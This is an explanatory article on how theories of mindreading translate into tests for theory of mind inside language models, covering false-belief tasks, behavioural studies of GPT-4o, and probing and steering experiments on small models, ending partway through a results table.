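# What inside a language model would count as theory of mind: the tests implied by theory-theory, simulation theory and minimal accounts

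## False beliefs, three theories of mindreading, and the tools for looking inside a language model

Theory of mind, also called mindreading, is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions to oneself and other people, and to use them to predict and explain what people do. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term "theory of mind" in 1978, when they asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. Neither name implies a particular view of how the ability works, although "theory" can sound as if it does.

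Psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about how mindreading works. Some hold that people apply a body of knowledge about minds, some that people use their own mind as a model of the other person's, and some that much of mindreading requires no concept of belief. Since about 2023 the dispute has extended to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models answer many of the questions that psychologists wrote for children, and researchers disagree about whether those answers amount to theory of mind. Part of this disagreement comes from the older one, because people who differ about what mindreading consists of will also differ about what they would need to find inside a machine before crediting it with the ability.

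### The false-belief task

Correct predictions about other people are weak evidence of mindreading when those people's beliefs are true. If a man wants bananas that hang out of reach and there is a box nearby, an observer can predict that he will fetch the box from his wishes and beliefs, or just from facts about bananas and boxes. Commenting on the chimpanzee work in 1978, the philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that thinking about the world alone gives the wrong prediction when someone's belief is false.

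Wimmer and Perner (1983), in *Beliefs about beliefs*, turned this into an experiment with children aged three to nine. In the best-known version of the story, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out. While he is away, someone moves it to a green cupboard. The child then has to point to where Maxi will look when he comes back. Each child saw two such sketches. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. Forgetting explains little of this, since children in the middle group had forgotten where the object was at first in only about 20% of their errors.

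The sketches then went on. The protagonist now wanted either to mislead a rival about the object or to tell a friend the truth. Children who had correctly said that he would search the old place also worked out, 85% of the time, that he would send the rival to the new place and the friend to the old one. (He is wrong about where the object is, so his lie happens to be true.)

*Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) simplified the procedure into the version most people know. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Another doll, Anne, moves the marble to her own box. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it. As controls, the experimenter then asks where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning. In the second trial, the marble goes into the experimenter's pocket instead,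 so the child has three places to choose from.

Of 27 typically developing children, 23 passed both trials, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome. Only 4 of 20 autistic children passed, although the autistic group had a higher average mental age than either comparison group. Every child answered every control question correctly. The 16 autistic children who failed all pointed to where the marble really was. On the second trial it was in the pocket, so a simple preference for the box can't explain their answers. Baron-Cohen and colleagues concluded that autistic children as a group fail to use a theory of mind, but noted that the four who passed might well have one.

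This became the standard test because four-year-olds can follow it, its control questions identify children who have lost track of the story, and wrong answers are informative, since children who fail usually give the real location. But failure does not prove that a child lacks the concept of false belief. A child who has it must still follow two characters, notice that Sally could not have seen the move, and remember both places. The main problem for anyone studying the mechanism is that a correct answer does not show how the child reached it.

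### Three accounts of what goes on in the mindreader's head

According to theory-theory, people read minds by applying a body of knowledge about how mental states cause behaviour. For example, seeing something produces a belief about it, and a belief together with a desire produces an action. Leslie (2000) explains that predicting what Sally will do requires considering both her desire for the marble and her belief about where it is. People can also use this knowledge to infer mental states from behaviour. If they see Sally walk to the basket, they can infer that she wants the marble and thinks it is there. Some theory-theorists think children build this knowledge by forming and testing hypotheses, much as scientists do, while others think it is an innate structure that matures.

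Simulation theory holds that people put themselves in another person's situation, run their own reasoning on it, and attribute the result to that person, rather than relying on a body of knowledge about minds. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, describes the simulator as asking "How would I behave if I were in their shoes", with the other person's beliefs and desires in place of one's own. To predict where Sally will look, one imagines having left a marble in a basket and wanting it back, and decides to look in the basket. The method works only if the simulator keeps the marble's real location, which Sally does not know, out of the imagined situation. Philosophers call this quarantine.

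The psychologist Ian Apperly and the philosopher Stephen Butterfill proposed the minimal account. They accept that adults can reason about beliefs, slowly and with effort, but argue that much of what looks like belief tracking, in infants and in quick everyday judgements, uses a simpler record of where an agent last encountered an object, which they call a registration. Sally's registration places the marble in the basket. When Anne moves the marble, the registration goes out of date, and someone who expects agents to act on their registrations will expect Sally to go to the basket.

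All three accounts give the answer "basket", but so does an account without mindreading. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, point out that a participant can pass by using the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, without attributing any belief to anyone. Psychologists who study infants have argued over the same rule for years, because infants' looking times in similar scenes fit it about as well as they fit real belief tracking. A 2020 study, *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, did not rule out this explanation, though it favored a different one.

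The lying sketch is harder to handle this way, since a rule about where people look doesn't predict what a liar will say. But one can always add a rule that people who want to mislead will name some place other than where they last saw the thing, and do the same for each new kind of question. The rule-follower then uses a separate rule for each kind of question, while someone who attributes beliefs derives all the answers from a single state (what Maxi thinks). The answers to one story, or to a hundred stories of the same type, don't reveal which process produced them.

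### Matching behaviour and matching computation

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, centre their argument on the difference between matching human behaviour and matching the human computation. Suppose a person observes an action A and infers a mental state M by some computation f, and a language model given the same A infers M′ by some computation f′. The model matches human behaviour if M = M′, and it matches the human computation if f = f′. Hu and colleagues compare this to multiplication. A program that looks up every product in a stored table gives the same answers as someone who has learned long multiplication, so whether it "can multiply" depends on whether the question is about its answers or its method.

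Their other example is a robot. Animals and children who see a red dot on their forehead in a mirror and reach for their own forehead are commonly credited with recognising themselves. An engineer could make a robot pass this test by programming it to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera registers a red dot. That would not show that the robot recognises itself, or that the test is useless for children.

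The claim that a language model "has" theory of mind can mean at least three things. The weakest version is that the language model gives the answers people give. A stronger version is that it also reaches them by the computation people use. The strongest adds that this shared computation is theory-like, meaning that it uses a model of how minds produce behaviour to work backwards from behaviour to mental states. Simulation theorists would reject the strongest version even for people.

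Hu and colleagues use the distinction to explain why findings on language models seem to contradict each other. They cite Michal Kosinski, who gave false-belief stories to eleven models and found that GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about the level of six-year-olds. Tomer Ullman, one of Hu's two co-authors, showed that small changes to such stories could throw models off. In the original version of one story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label. A typical change was to make the bag transparent so that she could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often still said she believed it was chocolate. Success on the original stories supports a claim about behaviour, while failures on the altered ones are meant to count against a claim about computation, so both can be right.

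The failures are less decisive than they look, however. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report a later analysis of the same altered stories, which found that many of the errors arose because the model did not infer that people can see into a transparent bag. Many of the errors disappeared once the experimenters stated this explicitly. A model that can track beliefs may therefore still fail the tests because it misunderstands the objects in the story. The models tested were also older ones. By 2026 the strongest models match people on many of the tests, according to van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, though small changes in wording or format still impair their performance.

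Harder behavioural tests help up to a point. Moore and colleagues built a game in which a persuader has to get someone to choose one of three policy proposals by deciding which facts to disclose. The target was a bot that responded only to relevant information, not to rhetoric. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 excelled when it could see in advance what the bot knew and wanted. When it had to find this out by asking, it did no better than chance, whereas human persuaders did moderately well in both conditions. So o3 was much better at using a description of a mind than at getting one for itself. But this may reflect poor planning (o3 may not have asked the right questions) as much as poor mindreading, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

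If the question is about computation, we have to say which computation to look for. Hu and colleagues leave f open because nobody has established how human mindreading works. We therefore cannot check a model against the human computation itself, but we can compare it with the candidates that the three theories propose.

Applying these theories to language models needs a defence, because they were developed to explain people. Van Duijn and colleagues doubt that any of them helps much with language models. Children acquire mindreading through joint attention, pretend play and conversation, while a language model learns almost entirely from text and needs many times more of it than a child hears. Simulation seems to require a body and emotions of one's own. They do see a parallel between simulation and the way language models write in a character's voice, and they allow that a model could distil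 something like folk psychology from the stories in its training data (the plot of Little Red Riding Hood depends on a false belief), but they consider the question open.

One can defend applying these theories to a language model by reading them as claims about the steps of a procedure. Keller and Eisenmann draw on the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem an information-processing system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical material that carries the procedure out. Theory-theory, simulation theory and the minimal account differ over the procedure, which can run on neurons or chips. This reading leaves out much that simulation theorists care about, such as feeling one's way into another's distress, and keeps only their idea that the same machinery serves for oneself and for others. A model that met none of the three descriptions might still have theory of mind.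 It might do the job in a fourth way that psychologists have had no reason to propose, since no person does it like that.

### What one can look at, and what one can change

A language model is easier to study than a person in one respect. A researcher who has the model's files can record every number it computes between reading the story and answering, and can change any of them.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, one common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and the model then converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. If the text is "Sally will look for the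 marble in the", the model answers correctly if it gives "basket" a higher probability than "box".

One part of a layer processes each position in the text separately. The other consists of attention heads, the only components that carry information from one position to another. For each position, a head computes how relevant each earlier position is and passes along a mixture of information from those positions, weighted by relevance. This is how the vector for "bat" can lose its animal associations when "baseball" comes earlier in the sentence. Heads can specialise. In one well-studied pattern, a head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and brings forward the token that followed it, so that the model can predict a repetition.

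No layer replaces the vectors it receives. It computes something from them and adds the result. If $h_{\ell}$ is the vector at some position after layer $\ell$, and $F_{\ell}$ is what that layer computes, then

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + F_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}).$$

This running total is the residual stream. A much later layer can still use what an early layer adds to it. The vectors' values on a particular input are the model's activations, and the story can affect the answer only through them. If a model keeps any record of what Sally believes, that record is in the activations, at some layer and position.

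A probe is a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from a model's activations. Probes are usually linear. They multiply the activation vector by a learned weight vector $w$, add a constant, and use the sign of the result as a yes or no. To look for beliefs, researchers run the model on many stories like Maxi's, label each story with what the protagonist believes, and train a probe on the activations. They can train a second probe on what is actually true in the story, which is the reader's view. If both probes work on stories they were not trained on, the activations hold Maxi's belief and the real location as separate pieces of information. The classifier has to be simple because a powerful one might work out the answer itself from story details in the activations.

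A steering vector $v$ is added to the activations while the model is running, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The weights of a successful probe are one natural choice for $v$. If adding the belief direction makes the model answer that Maxi will look in the green cupboard, the direction is probably involved in how the model answers. The experimenter should also ask the model where the chocolate really is, since a vector that merely made the word "green" more likely would make that answer wrong too. Another kind of intervention, the interchange intervention, puts in activations recorded from a different story.

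A probe shows that a simple classifier can read a piece of information from a model's activations. An intervention adds evidence about whether the model uses that information to produce its answer. Van Duijn and colleagues rate the behavioural evidence on theory of mind in language models as extensive and the evidence from both probes and interventions as sparse. One reason is that probes and interventions need access to a model's weights, which has mostly confined this work to small models and narrow tasks.

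In the best-known success with these tools, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict legal Othello moves from lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules. They could recover the state of the board from the model's activations, and when they edited that internal board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited one. Their probes were nonlinear, however, so there was some suspicion that the probes, not the model, had worked out the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues then showed that linear probes can also recover the board if each square is labelled "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, but not if it is labelled "black" or "white". A search for "what Sally believes" could likewise fail because the model stores something close to it under a description the researcher has not tried, such as the last place where Sally handled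 the marble, in which case choosing a label already means choosing between theories.

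## What theory-theory asks for: a belief variable with a causal role

Researchers who search a language model's activations for "what Sally believes", rather than for the last place she handled the marble, are siding with theory-theory. A machine that understood Sally by using a theory would need something inside it that plays the role of her belief. That role depends on what "theory" means, and theory-theorists have used the word in several senses.

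### What kind of theory

The developmental psychologists Alison Gopnik, Andrew Meltzoff and Henry Wellman are among those who literally mean that children are like scientists. In their review *Theory Theory To The Max*, Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols quote Gopnik and Meltzoff's 1997 book, which describes adults' everyday understanding as the theory most people have reached by the time they are "too old and stupid to do more theorizing". According to Gopnik and Wellman, a theory is abstract and coherent, it predicts and explains, it interprets evidence instead of merely recording it, and its holder can revise it. They find all of these features in what children learn about minds between the ages of two and four.

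Leslie (2000), in *How to acquire a 'representational theory of mind'*, objects that the list is too broad. A child who speaks English has a grammar with abstract categories such as "noun phrase". Its rules form a system, cover sentences she has never heard, and turn sounds into meanings, and the grammar changes as she learns. It therefore has every mark on the list, although the child is not a linguist. Leslie proposes instead that a specialised mechanism gives children the concept of belief, much as colour vision lets an infant pick out red things without any theory of redness. Commonsense theories about why people get things wrong come later and depend on the concept. He points out that people with IQs around 64 have great difficulty with even elementary science, yet those who are not autistic can pass false-belief tasks. That would be odd if children worked out what beliefs are by the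 methods of science.

The dispute is partly about whether children who start to pass the false belief task, at around age four, have just acquired the concept of belief. According to Westra (2016), in *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task*, Gopnik, Wellman and the psychologist Josef Perner are among those who think they have, and nativists such as Leslie deny it. Perner gives the most detailed account of what the children acquire. He says that three-year-olds think of people as mentally connected to situations, and so cannot conceive of a connection to a situation that does not exist. Four-year-olds, on his account, discover that beliefs are representations, which can misrepresent the world. In his later version, a child who thinks Sally believes the marble is in the basket thinks that Sally evaluates a mental representation of the marble being there.

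Leslie has two objections to this explanation. It replaces one difficult concept with several harder ones, such as "evaluates" and "representation", and someone would then have to explain how a four-year-old acquires them. It also fits too many states of mind, since Sally can hope, want or pretend that the marble is in the basket, and each of these is an attitude to a representation. Adding that she evaluates the representation in the way one does when believing would make the explanation circular.

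Little of the debate about children applies to language models. One general training procedure sets all their weights, which then stay fixed, so any revision of a theory would have to appear as a difference between training checkpoints. Leslie and his opponents would mostly agree that a mature mindreader should have a state that represents belief and is used to make predictions. They disagree about out-of-date photographs, which a general theory of representation covers but Leslie's mechanism does not. Leslie's objection about hoping and pretending is still useful because it shows what else a supposed belief state might be.

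### Four conditions

From these accounts one can derive what a belief variable in a machine would have to do.

1. The same kind of state holds what an agent believes, whatever the belief is about, however the agent came by it (by seeing, by being told or by inference) and whoever the agent is.
2. The state stands for belief, and not for something that often goes along with it, such as the truth, what the agent wants or what she is pretending.
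3. Together with a state for what the agent wants, it determines the action that the machine predicts.
4. When a story reports an action but not the belief behind it, the machine works back from the action to the belief, and records the result in the same kind of state.

Two people in a story can disagree, so a general belief variable still needs a separate value for each person. These values must share a format, so that a probe trained to read Sally's beliefs about marbles, in stories where she sees things happen, also reads Maxi's beliefs about a train time, formed from what he has heard.

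The link with desire allows a sharper test than the usual false-belief question. The predicted action is $a = F(b, d)$, where $b$ is the belief and $d$ the desire, so the effect of changing $b$ should depend on $d$. Suppose Sally wants her marble, and an experimenter changes the model's record of where she believes it is from "basket" to "box". The model should now predict that she will go to the box. In another story, Sally is afraid of a spider and has to put her hand into one of the two containers. Changing where she believes the spider is from "basket" to "box" should switch the predicted choice from the box to the basket. A steering vector that only made "box" a likelier word would push both predictions towards the box, as would changing a state that stored only the place the story associates with Sally.

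Working backwards uses the same function. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(b \mid a, d) \propto P(a \mid b, d)\,P(b).$$

In words, a belief is a good explanation of an action to the extent that it was plausible beforehand and would have led someone with that desire to act in that way. The term $P(a \mid b, d)$ is the knowledge that the machine already uses to predict actions, so a machine with a single theory does not need a second body of knowledge for explaining them. Moore and colleagues draw a related line between causal theory of mind, which treats mental states as causes of behaviour, and associative theory of mind, which maps cues about mental states onto likely behaviour. They credit people with the causal kind and OpenAI's o3 with the associative kind. (o3 still outdid human persuaders when the targets were people and not the bot, so persuading people apparently does not take the causal kind.)

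### GPT-4o, fruit and films

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested a language model against requirements much like these, using only its answers. They hold that a theory of mind must be coherent, abstract and consistent. A coherent theory combines costs, beliefs and desires systematically. An abstract theory works the same way in situations that differ only on the surface. In a consistent theory, predictions from mental states to actions agree with inferences from actions to mental states. Their tests of abstractness and consistency do not require the theory to be a human one. A model that assumed people head for food they dislike could pass them if it assumed this everywhere.

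They call their first test ContainerWorld. A character, Jason, stands in the corner of a room next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away in the opposite corner. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about each container, and he likes both fruits or only one of them. He will go to one container and take something from it. Nine combinations of beliefs, three possible desires and nine combinations of contents make 243 stories. For each, the researchers asked GPT-4o which container Jason would open, and used the probabilities it assigned to "box" and "basket" as its prediction.

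They compared these predictions with HumanToM, a set of rules that weighs what Jason wants and believes against the cost of the walk, and with versions that lacked one or more of these ingredients. GPT-4o agreed best with the full version, but that version's lead depends on a small part of the test. Jason has a reason to cross the room only if he thinks the box holds nothing but fruit he dislikes and the basket holds some he likes. This is true in 4 of the 27 combinations of belief and desire, so a model that always answered "box" would be right 85% of the time. GPT-4o did better than that because it sent Jason across the room in some of the right cases.

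MovieWorld has the same structure, with genres in place of fruits and waiting in place of walking. The character is at a foreign film festival where he doesn't speak the language. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each lasts two hours. Each is an action film, a romance or an action-romance. GPT-4o again agreed best with HumanToM, but less closely than before, and the second-best match was now a version that ignores beliefs altogether.

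The researchers then correlated GPT-4o's answers in one world with its answers to the matching questions in the other. They did this for its predictions of the character's actions and for its inferences from those actions about what he believed, what he wanted, or both.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Stories in each world | Correlation between worlds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| What he will do | 243 | .48 | .41 to .56 |
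| What he believes | 54 | .78 | .68 to .85 |
| What he wants | 162 | .18 | .09 to .27 |
| What he believes and wants | 18 | .39 | .20 to .57 |

Muchovej and colleagues expected a model with an abstract theory to show correlations close to 1. They accept that GPT-4o's belief inferences resemble an abstract representation, but conclude that it has no such representation for mental states as a whole.

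GPT-4o might still have had a separate small theory for each world, so a third study tested for consistency within each. The stricter measure applied Bayes' rule to GPT-4o's own action predictions to work out which beliefs and desires it should infer from an action, then compared these with the ones it did infer. The more lenient measure put the inferred belief or desire back into the story and checked whether GPT-4o then predicted the action it had just explained. This is easier to pass because many different beliefs can explain the same action. GPT-4o fell short of the ceiling on both measures in both worlds.

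### How much the correlations can bear

These results count against a single causal model behind all of GPT-4o's answers, but less heavily than the paper's title implies, partly because the two worlds don't match closely enough. In ContainerWorld, Jason can take an apple from a container of apples and oranges and leave the oranges, but in MovieWorld nobody can watch the action in an action-romance without the romance. Someone who likes action films and dislikes romances could sensibly wait for a pure action film, while the matching character in ContainerWorld has no reason to walk past a mixed box. A reasoner with a good theory of mind could therefore give different answers in the two worlds. Muchovej and colleagues suggest that the weaker agreement in MovieWorld probably comes from changing the cost from effort to time.

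A few errors can also lower the correlation a lot, because so few stories call for the less common answer. Suppose a model gave yes-or-no answers, got all 243 right in ContainerWorld, and in MovieWorld missed only half of the 36 in which the character should choose the later film. Its answers in the two worlds would agree 93% of the time, but the correlation would be only .68. GPT-4o's correlation of .48 is lower, but that does not mean the model answered at random in either world.

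The gap between beliefs and desires is the reverse of what we would expect if a language model developed like a child, because children understand that people want different things well before they understand that people can have false beliefs. GPT-4o may represent beliefs more abstractly than desires, but the gap could also come from the stories. The stories used for belief questions also gave the true contents of the containers or the true genres of the films. A model that assumed the character was right would therefore give matching answers in both worlds and get a high correlation without tracking anyone's beliefs. When the model had to infer a desire, the stories gave it nothing comparable to copy. The published correlations can't distinguish between these explanations.

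Some of the backward questions also have no good answer. Under HumanToM's rules, a character who likes both fruits never has a reason to cross the room. But such a character crosses it in 9 of the 54 stories about beliefs, and in 45 of the 162 stories about desires, no permitted desire explains the walk. Unless the scoring leaves these stories out, a perfect reasoner would score below the maximum on the lenient measure too. Muchovej and colleagues go on to describe GPT-4o's predictions and inferences as unrelated, which is a much stronger claim than that they don't agree perfectly.

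The study didn't measure how consistent people would be, since HumanToM is a program and there were no human participants. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) discuss some evidence in both directions in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*. Jennifer Amsterlaw and Wellman found that a child may use two or three different theories of mind on different tasks on the same day. Adults seem more consistent. Chris Baker and colleagues showed people cartoons of a hungry student looking for a food truck and asked them what she wanted and what she thought she would find. A program that applied Bayes' rule to a model of rational planning predicted their judgements very well. This is evidence that adults are consistent within one kind of scene, but it doesn't show how well their answers about fruit would predict their answers about films.

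Muchovej and colleagues tested only one model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, in November 2024. They chose it as the most advanced widely available model at the time. They expect other language models to do no better, because such models struggle to recover causal models from statistical regularities, but they allow that larger ones might do better and did not test either possibility.

Even a clear failure would not show that GPT-4o lacks a belief variable. It could have one that meets the first two conditions but misjudge how much people mind waiting. It would then predict the wrong film for someone whose beliefs it had tracked correctly. Enough special-purpose rules could also produce consistent answers in two such small worlds without a belief variable.

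### A theory stored as a program

Leslie complained that theory-theorists seldom write down the theory they attribute to children. Chandra and colleagues write one down as a programming language called memo, which cognitive scientists use to build models of social reasoning. Its vocabulary includes "knows", "wants", "chooses" and "thinks", and a user combines these words into a program about a particular situation. In one example, Zoe is looking for Ali, who has gone to one of several bars, and the program predicts which bar she will try. Chandra and colleagues identify the theory of mind with the language, and compare each program to a model built by applying the theory. A fixed diagram with one box for belief and one for desire could not be the theory in this sense, because it cannot represent a second person or what Zoe thinks Ali thinks.

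Most of the theory is built into memo's compiler, the software that checks programs and runs them. Suppose a programmer mistakenly writes that Zoe goes to whichever bar Ali is in, though she doesn't know which bar that is. A general-purpose probabilistic language will accept this model and predict that Zoe and Ali are almost certain to meet. Memo's compiler stops with an error, because Zoe can't act on a fact she has no access to. Memo contains nothing about bars or distances, so the programmer has to supply those.

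This separation further weakens the inference from MovieWorld. Judging how unpleasant an 85-minute wait is compared with a walk across a room is a matter of world knowledge, so on this account GPT-4o could get it wrong and still have an intact theory of mind.

Chandra and colleagues also gave a language model, DeepSeek v4, the manual for memo and told it to write memo code for each problem. One problem asks about Travis, who lives in San Diego, looks up which University of California campus his friend Rachel attends, and then buys a plane ticket. The question is whether he thinks she is at Irvine. DeepSeek listed the campuses, guessed how well each means of travel suits each of them, and wrote a memo program. The program's answer was that he probably doesn't, since Irvine is close enough to drive to. The inference from the ticket to the campus took place in memo, so a probe of DeepSeek's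 activations would not have found it. DeepSeek did do some of the mindreading, because it had to recognise that the question was about someone's mind and write that Travis knows where Rachel studies.

A language model could have learned something like the compiler in training, as a set of components. Chandra and colleagues propose no test for this, but their account implies what one should look like. Asking the model to state its theory would not help, because users of memo can't see into the compiler, and its developers can rewrite its internals without changing any prediction. Failing to find one fixed belief direction would be only weak evidence against this, because memo creates a new variable for each person and each level of "thinks". Better evidence would be a group of components that builds belief states in stories of every kind. Disabling these components should worsen the model's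 predictions in stories about fruit and in stories about films, without harming its knowledge of either subject.

The error message about Zoe suggests a test that such a theory could fail. In a story where Zoe doesn't know where Ali is, we could replace the activations that record his actual location with those from a story in which he is somewhere else. The model's answer to "Where is Ali?" should change, but its prediction of where Zoe will look should not. If the prediction also changes, the model lacks the rule that memo's compiler enforces, regardless of what a probe can read from its activations.

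Chandra and colleagues illustrate such a leak with memo-junior, a reduced language that removes "thinks" (and "observes", which updates beliefs on evidence) but keeps "knows". They offer it as a sketch of a three-year-old's theory of mind. In their example, a child finds a pencil in a candy box and has to say what a friend outside the room will expect to find there. A program in full memo keeps one variable for what the child knows about the contents and another for what the friend believes, and it predicts that the friend will say candy. In memo-junior, the closest statement one can write is that the friend knows the contents. This gives her a pointer to the child's own variable, so the program predicts that she will say pencil. If an experimenter changed the child's variable from a pencil to a button, the memo-junior prediction would change to a button, while the full memo prediction would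 still be candy. A language model that worked in either way would answer correctly as long as everyone in the story was right about the world.

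## Whether belief probes and steering vectors transfer between tasks

A probe that reads Sally's belief from a model's activations may have learned to detect beliefs, or it may have learned to detect something that accompanies false beliefs in stories about marbles, such as a phrase like "while she was away". Either kind of probe would do equally well on stories like those in its training set. Theory-theory requires one kind of state for beliefs on any topic and from any source, so the obvious check is to apply a probe or steering vector made from one set of problems, unchanged, to another set. This check doesn't depend on the model's estimate of how much people mind waiting, unlike Muchovej and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4o's answers about fruit and films.

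Researchers describe several different results as generalisation. The old probe may work unchanged on new material, a new probe trained the same way may work there, or the same attention heads may be informative for both the old and new material. Only the first result shows that the model uses a common code. If a new probe works on video, for example, the model has the information there too, but perhaps in a different form.

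Transfer tests also vary in how much the new task differs from the original. In a story that recurs in this literature, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she is busy. The table lists changes one could make to the story after training a probe on it, roughly from the weakest test to the strongest.

| What changes | Example | What the probe can no longer rely on |
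|---|---|---|
| Wording | Noor "misses" the swap instead of not seeing it | Particular phrases |
| Question | What Noor will do, instead of what she believes | The form of the belief question |
| Source of the belief | A colleague tells Noor what is in the pitcher, and she never looks | A record of what she saw |
| Benchmark | Stories by other writers, with other layouts and cues | The habits of one set of stories |
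| Modality | A video of the swap | Anything about the words |

This order is only rough, because a new benchmark may contain the same moved objects and absent owners. Changing the source of the belief is the most useful change for choosing between the theories. One example is moving from a story that states a belief outright to one where the reader must infer it. A probe that had learned to detect registrations should fail when Noor has only been told about the milk, because she has not encountered it herself.

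### BigToM and its three tasks

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) ran the first test of this kind, using the BigToM benchmark (Gandhi et al., 2023). A language model wrote the benchmark's stories from a template that specifies what the protagonist wants, perceives and believes, and then an event that changes the situation. Each story has two versions that differ only in a sentence saying whether the protagonist sees the change. In one story, someone swaps the milk that Noor is using. She has a true belief about the milk if she sees the swap and a false one if she doesn't.

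Zhu and colleagues used three of the benchmark's tasks, each with two answer options:

- Forward belief: the story reports whether Noor saw the swap, and the model chooses what she believes.
- Forward action: the story reports the same thing, and the model chooses what she will do, which also depends on her wanting oat milk.
- Backward belief: the story reports what Noor does next but not whether she saw the swap, and the model works back to what she believes.

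The backward task is close to the fourth condition on a belief variable. For each task, the researchers reported the model's accuracy on true-belief stories, its accuracy on false-belief stories, and the share of stories for which it answered both versions correctly.

The main model was Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small chat model with seven billion parameters. On forward belief it answered 95% of the true-belief stories correctly but only 33% of the false-belief ones, where guessing would give 50%. It usually said that Noor believed whatever was true. These baselines are now dated, as *Simulated Annealing Enhances Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that small models score near the ceiling on BigToM except on backward inference. GPT-4 also struggled with backward inference in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, getting 53% of the false-belief stories right,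 against 98% on forward belief.

### What the attention heads hold

To look for beliefs, Zhu and colleagues gave Mistral a story followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", with no question. They recorded the output of every attention head at the last token and fitted a separate linear probe to each head. One set of probes was trained to classify the statement as true or false from the reader's view, and another set from the view of Noor, a character in the story.

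Probes for the reader's view worked on many heads, and the best reached 97.8% accuracy, averaged over 100 random splits. Probes for the protagonist's belief were at chance on most heads, but a group in the middle layers did better, with the best reaching 78.3%. In their survey, van Duijn and colleagues conclude from these results that the model keeps the two perspectives separate.

Zhu and colleagues then trained a joint probe to sort statements into four classes: true for both Noor and the reader, true only for Noor, true only for the reader, and true for neither. The best head reached 79.0% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

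This four-way result is weaker evidence for a record of Noor's belief than it looks. A head might store only whether the statement is true and whether Noor saw the swap. Plotted on two axes, these facts put the four classes at the corners of a square, and a straight line can separate any one corner from the other three. A linear four-way probe could therefore score perfectly even if the head stored nothing about what Noor believes.

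The probe for Noor's belief alone is much harder to pass in this way. She believes the statement if it is true and she saw the swap, or if it is false and she didn't, and these cases lie at opposite corners. No straight line separates them from the other two, so a linear probe on such a head could get at most three corners right, or 75%. Zhu and colleagues used 75% as their statistical baseline, and their ten best heads beat it by only about one to three percentage points. Probes with a hidden layer did better overall, but the hidden layer itself could have combined the two facts.

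### Steering with the directions that the probes found

The probes also supply directions for steering. Zhu and colleagues picked the 16 heads whose probes worked best and shifted their outputs while the model was writing its answer. If $z_k$ is the output of head $k$ and $Q_k$ maps it back into the residual stream, the intervention changes what the attention part of a layer adds:

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \sum_{k} Q_k\left(z_k + \alpha\,\sigma_k\,\theta_k\right).$$

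Here $\theta_k$ is the chosen direction, $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and $\alpha$ is the strength. For heads outside the chosen 16, the extra term is zero.

They tried four directions on forward belief. A random one left Mistral's false-belief accuracy at 0.33, and the direction from the probe for the protagonist's belief did not help either (0.30). Steering against the direction for the reader's view raised accuracy to 0.49. The best direction, from the joint probe's class for statements true for the protagonist and false for the reader, doubled false-belief accuracy to 0.66 but lowered true-belief accuracy from 0.95 to 0.85.

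So the direction that should most directly represent Noor's belief had no effect, while the one that worked came from a probe that doesn't need a record of her belief. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a strong signal for the reader's view may have overpowered the protagonist's. Some of Mistral's original mistakes support this explanation. In one story, a cat crushes Juan's tomatoes while he is out of the kitchen. Mistral picked the letter of the option saying that he knew, but then wrote that Juan "believes the tomatoes are ripe and perfect, but they are actually" crushed. At least two other answers that steering corrected had the same form. In these cases the model could produce the right belief, but the real state of affairs interfered with its choice of letter.

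For the transfer test, Zhu and colleagues applied the joint direction from forward belief to the other two tasks without fitting anything new. They repeated everything with DeepSeek-7B, a chat model of the same size. The arrows in the table go from the unsteered to the steered model.

| Model and task | True-belief accuracy | False-belief accuracy | False-belief accuracy with a random direction | Both versions right |
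|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, forward belief (source of the direction) | 0.95 → 0.85 | 0.33 → 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.31 → 0.58 |
| Mistral, forward action | 0.92 → 0.90 | 0.30 → 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.26 → 0.33 |
| Mistral, backward belief | 0.91 → 0.73 | 0.22 → 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.16 → 0.22 |
| DeepSeek, forward belief (source of the direction) | 0.73 → 0.63 | 0.47 → 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.37 → 0.38 |
| DeepSeek, forward action | 0.77 → 0.75 | 0.48 → 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.37 |
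| DeepSeek, backward belief | 0.64 → 0.57 | 0.50 → 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.29 → 0.28 |

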